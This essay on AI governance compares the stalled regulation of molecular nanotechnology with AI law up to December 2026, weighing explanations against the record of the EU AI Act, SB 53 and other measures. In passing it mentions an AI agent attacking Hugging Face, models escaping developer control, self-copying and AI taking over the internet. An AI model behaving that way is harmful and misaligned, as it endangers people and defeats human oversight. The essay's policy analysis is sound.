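Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Much of the diplomatic record fits this argument. After three years of summits, there was no treaty limiting frontier AI. The most concrete step between the two leading powers, the incident channel, came two months after an AI agent had attacked a company, though there is no proof that the attack led to it.

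The argument applies less well to domestic and EU law. Legislators passed the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the Hugging Face attack and without any AI catastrophe. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first big one might be irreversible.

Hashim and colleagues argue that governance is moving. They point to new federal bills, to members of Congress who want to ban recursive self-improvement, and above all to California, which could act early in 2027. They concede that the prospects for a federal law look grim if only a few months remain to act. Their optimism rests mostly on bills and promises. Supporters of nanotechnology guidelines had much the same in 2003, when the House voted for a study of safeguards against self-replicating machines.

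The instruments themselves were at very different stages:

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force, with first formal requests sent in August | A rule with enforcement beginning |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | A rule without enforcement |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | An enforceable rule about disclosure, with small penalties |
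| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | A rule without enforcement |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No rule |
| California's November proposals | Waiting for the legislature | No rule |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Proposals in Congress | No rule |
| White House commitment | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | No rule, but a public pledge |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September | No rule limiting development |
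| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed in Congress | No rule |

Rules that make companies disclose what they are doing went from voluntary frameworks to binding law in about two years, so they have not stalled. "Stalled" is closer to the truth for rules that would make a company stop. SB 1047 failed, its successors are drafts, and the pledges leave the decision with the companies. The main exception is the AI Office, which already has the legal power to take a model off the European market.

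Whether that power is real depends on people as much as on law. Thirty-six evaluators would have to show that a model is unacceptably dangerous, against a company that knows far more about it and has strong reasons to dispute their finding. American officials may also have more influence than the law gives them. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act, by requiring a licence before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Such informal approval can stop a dangerous model quickly, but it can also end whenever the White House changes its mind, and a company that disagrees with a decision has no published standard to appeal to.

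## What each explanation predicts for AI, and how the predictions fare

Every explanation of the nanotechnology stall fits the stall, because each was proposed after the outcome was known. A better test is what each one predicts about another technology. AI is a good candidate because it has attracted similar warnings and its outcome is still open.

### What one case can show

Writers on AI governance more often look to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful as a source of concepts and warnings. One proposal borrows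 the concept of deterrence, suggesting that rival powers keep each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening the computers it would need. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Hatz chose works meant to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it isn't surprising that they contain some. Prediction is also harder than warning, because it requires the same causes to be at work in both cases, whereas a warning only has to be worth checking. Some of the works Hatz reviews include the caveat that they draw on a single history and that no one can know how it might otherwise have gone.

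Vermeer's 2024 RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph. People succeeded in developing all of these technologies. Molecular nanotechnology is worth adding because comparing AI only with technologies that arrived leaves out warnings about those that didn't.

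A failure to control assemblers wouldn't show that nobody can control frontier AI, because Vermeer's criteria may call for different kinds of governance in the two cases. He thinks nuclear-style international control might suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical things that inspectors can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap, he would look to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted institutions agreed on norms. Frontier AI is expensive for now, and training it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, although a thief could copy a finished model. Assemblers would have been dangerous and cheap if Reynolds was right that small laboratories and ordinary carbon would be enough to make them.

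Vermeer quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who has himself drawn a lesson from nanotechnology, as saying that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

### People who have compared AI with nanotechnology

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that nanotechnology governance stalled because the field was divided. Drawing on Kaplan and Radin's study, they call the Drexler–Smalley exchange a missed opportunity to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. They contrast it with the work of the biologists at Asilomar and of the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete aims, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas feared that AI governance would stall as nanotechnology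 governance had, because people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, seemed to be at odds with people worried about much more capable future systems.

Their remedy is an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement among people who agree on what to do but disagree about why. They recommend it when action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Such an agreement might produce a law protecting employees who report dangers. One supporter may want employees to be able to report discrimination, and another may want them to be able to report a model escaping from its developer's control. Similarly, Drexler and Smalley could have agreed that somebody should check every few years whether any laboratory was close to building a replicator, even though Smalley would have expected the check to find nothing.

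Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, or be worded so vaguely that it commits nobody to anything. Drexler and Smalley, for example, could both have signed a statement in favour of responsible nanotechnology without changing their behaviour.

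Their diagnosis is less convincing than their remedy. Most scientists doubted Drexler's proposal, so the field was probably less divided than the magazine's two-sided exchange made it look. A more united field might have dismissed replicators sooner.

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, treat nanotechnology as a success. The field faced protests and a bombing campaign against researchers. They credit its survival to early discussion with a wide range of people, including activists, teachers and experts from other fields, which led to partnerships and agreed standards. They find the discussion of AI exclusionary by comparison, because the White House was mainly consulting company heads and the Senate preferred technical experts.

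Maynard helped lead the US government's work on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows the subject well but is also judging his own side's record. He and Dudley measure success by whether a useful technology won acceptance. Nanotechnology did well by that standard, but its success is weak evidence about replicators, which those partnerships did not regulate. Their warning about AI has held up better. Three years later the White House negotiated its main safety accord with six companies, and voters' dislike of unchecked AI probably contributed to the November election results.

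*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, a 2026 essay, asks whether a technology can survive if the image used to promote it fails. Nanotechnology was promoted as a tiny machine placing atoms one at a time, but its commercial successes came mostly from chemistry and materials science, and companies could sell them under other names. For example, televisions with quantum dots (crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size) are marketed as "QLED". The essay calls these two advantages separability and rebrandability. The third advantage was long-term funding, about $45 billion in federal money since 2001, which gave researchers time to find out what worked.

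The essay predicts that AI will have a harder time. The field's founders put the comparison with human intelligence into its name when they proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference. ChatGPT, the demonstration that made the image believable, is also the product. Private investors have put at least ten times as much money into AI as the government spent on nanotechnology, and the essay predicts "a violent repricing event" if the public stops believing in artificial general intelligence.

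This is a sensible account of the risk to investors, but it has less bearing on governance. A law based on the number of training operations doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks a model resembles a human mind. If that comparison were discredited and the models kept improving, the same rules would still apply.

*Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) finds that the United States governed biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI in the same way, by adapting existing statutes and filling the gaps with guidance and soft law. In September 2026 the federal government still seemed to be following this approach. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) was pleased that both President Trump and Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wanted to use existing law. But Lind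 makes Khan sound more opposed to new rules than she was, since the post he quotes says that officials should pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". California had already departed from this approach by writing a law specifically for frontier models.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A simple calculation shows why AI is a better test than nanotechnology. Suppose that someone is equally inclined to believe two explanations, that there was nothing yet to regulate and that rivalry prevented controls. The invented odds are an 80 per cent chance of a binding frontier AI law by 2026 if the missing machine was the obstacle, and 20 per cent if rivalry was. Once such laws exist, the probability of the first explanation becomes

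(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This person learns much less from the lack of a treaty limiting AI, because both explanations make it likely. If the chance of having no treaty were 70 per cent under the missing-machine explanation and 95 per cent under rivalry, their confidence in the missing-machine explanation would fall only to about 75 per cent. This calculation ignores the possibility that both explanations are true.

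If nanotechnology governance stalled because there was no assembler to regulate, AI rules should come after working systems. They mostly have. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties as such models spread, and wrote much of the final version after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. No government has yet banned superintelligence, which also fits the prediction because superintelligence does not exist.

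Incidents should also lead to rules, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stix and Maas give earlier examples of high-profile cases driving policy, such as the opposition to a discriminatory algorithm for British visa applications. But the main frontier laws came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and a series of proposals followed it in the United States. Vermeer thought a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed unless people agreed on the risks, but that an incident might create such agreement. The attack had not created it by December, perhaps because it killed nobody.

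Mirror life counts against a strong version of this explanation, because funders acted before anyone could make the organism. The weaker version, that people act once they can test the parts, suggests that rules on recursive self-improvement are possible before any system can design its successor without human help.

**Redefinition.** If officials ignored replicators because "nanotechnology" had come to mean small particles, AI laws should cover lesser harms and leave out catastrophic ones. This has happened only in part. The outright bans in the EU's AI Act concern practices such as social scoring, but the Act also imposes duties for systemic risk, and California's law explicitly addresses catastrophe. When the EU postponed part of the Act, it delayed the rules for uses such as screening job applicants and did not change the duties on the most powerful models, which is the opposite of what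 this explanation predicts.

AI governance could still drift toward narrower rules. Lind argues that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and that regulators should treat them differently. This is reasonable for a medical device, but if every rule applied only to a particular sector, none might cover a general-purpose model that escaped from a test, much as a law about dust did not cover self-copying machines.

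**Hype.** If hype explains why nanotechnology governance stalled, AI rules should fail after the market falls, because people disappointed by the promises also stop believing the warnings. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* compares the AI market with nanotechnology's boom and bust. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gives little sign that investors have abandoned the field, so the prediction remains untested.

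A crash in AI investment would help test the explanations because they predict different results. Rules should become harder to pass or enforce if hype was the problem, but easier if rivalry was, since companies and governments would have less to lose. The clearest test would be a crash in which investors lost money while the models kept improving, because if the models stopped improving too, legislators might reasonably drop some rules on the grounds that there was less danger.

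**Rivalry.** If competition prevented controls on nanotechnology, AI governance should stall even more, because far more is at stake. Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation is about 29 times what the US government has spent on nanotechnology in a quarter of a century. The valuation gives some idea of how much AI companies and their investors stand to lose, though it isn't directly comparable to a budget. Yet there are binding laws on AI and none on assemblers, so the simple form of the prediction is wrong.

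The rivalry explanation does better in a narrower form, which says that competition should matter most for rules that would make a country's own leading companies stop while others carried on. The EU, which has few frontier developers, gave its regulator the power to take a model off the market, while California, which has many, mostly requires them to publish and report. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Rivalry predicts this pattern, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because governments may also hesitate to stop companies when they disagree about how dangerous the next model will be.

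Stix and Maas's explanation predicts that a field as divided as AI will struggle to get rules. Experts in 2026 disagree about whether human extinction from AI is a serious possibility, but legislators in the EU, California and New York have passed laws. Disclosure rules may need less agreement, since people who expect different dangers can all want more information.

| If this caused the stall | AI should show | Record to December 2026 | Score |
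|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to regulate | Rules that follow working systems | Binding duties on existing models, no ban on superintelligence | Right so far |
| Nothing to regulate | New rules after incidents | Many American proposals after July 2026, none yet a binding limit | Partly right, still open |
| Redefinition | Laws that settle on lesser harms | Bans on lesser harms, but also duties about catastrophic ones | Mostly wrong |
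| Hype | Rules that fail after a market fall | No clear test | Untested |
| Rivalry, simple form | A worse stall than nanotechnology's | Laws in the EU, California and New York | Wrong |
| Rivalry, narrow form | No country stopping its own leading companies | Disclosure laws, but no treaty and no American limit | Right so far, though other causes could explain it |
| Divided experts | Few rules while experts disagree | Laws passed despite the disagreement | Wrong for disclosure, open for stricter rules |

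These scores depend on judgment. Someone who thinks SB 53 demands too little to count as a control would score rivalry higher. The narrow form of the rivalry prediction deserves less credit than a forecast made in 2007 would, because its wording reflects what has happened since.

### Was grey goo a false alarm?

Some people conclude instead that the warnings about nanotechnology were wrong and that those about AI may be too. Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* compares the fear of grey goo in the late 1990s with the present fear of superintelligent AI. Kitson's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) lists grey goo among overblown panics and reports that newspapers in the 1940s called early computers "the controlled monster".

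Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt one another.

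Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places such warnings in a long line of failed forecasts. In 1979, for example, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Not all of Mueller's examples support complacency. After the First World War, many people predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, probably with chemical weapons in mind. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, even though armies hardly used those weapons.

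A list of failed warnings also leaves out the ones that came true or that people acted on in time. *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, written for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the ozone layer as an example. Chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons were destroying it, and a treaty banned them before the damage became much worse. Nobody has assembled a fair sample of past warnings, so we can't work out the odds for AI from either kind, and the evidence about AI itself is more useful.

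On that evidence, AI and grey goo are very different. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Richard Jones, the physicist who opposed Drexler's approach, sees "close to zero progress" towards it since 2005. He thinks American scientists treated Drexler unfairly, but doubts that this held the technology back, because Europe, Japan, Korea and China had no reason to follow American academic politics. He argues that if a billion dollars a year for a decade could have built the technology, somebody would have built it.

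AI systems exist, and their abilities have improved quickly. Researchers can test one model for skills such as self-copying and repeat the test on the next. They can also study real failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

This reply justifies taking the warnings seriously, but it does not prove them. A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but not that a future model will have the goal of destroying humanity or the ability to do so. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists questioned such figures too little and that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He has a point about the journalists, but the warnings could still be true even if the industry benefits from them.

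Some arguments about AI also rely on the self-replicating machine from the earlier debate, which nobody has built. In these arguments, a superintelligent system designs "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators made of diamond-like material, and uses them to kill everyone. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes that a prominent critic, Émile Torres, cites the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether. The objection is fair against that scenario, since nobody knows whether such machines are possible, but it doesn't apply to scenarios that involve computer hacking or ordinary germs.

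Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had described the worst case because he feared the public would be so taken with nanotechnology's benefits that it would ignore the dangers. He thought the vivid scenario instead gave researchers a reason to disown his ideas. People who warn about AI run a similar risk if extinction is the only danger the public hears about, because anyone who finds extinction implausible may stop listening to better-supported warnings about hacking or weakened monitoring.

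The risk of a false alarm matters more for some rules than for others. If the worst fears about AI are mistaken, a company that reported its incidents and paid for an audit will have lost some time and money, but a ban lasting many years could deprive the public of new medicines and much else. Grey goo is therefore a better argument against a long ban than against inspecting the models that companies are already building.
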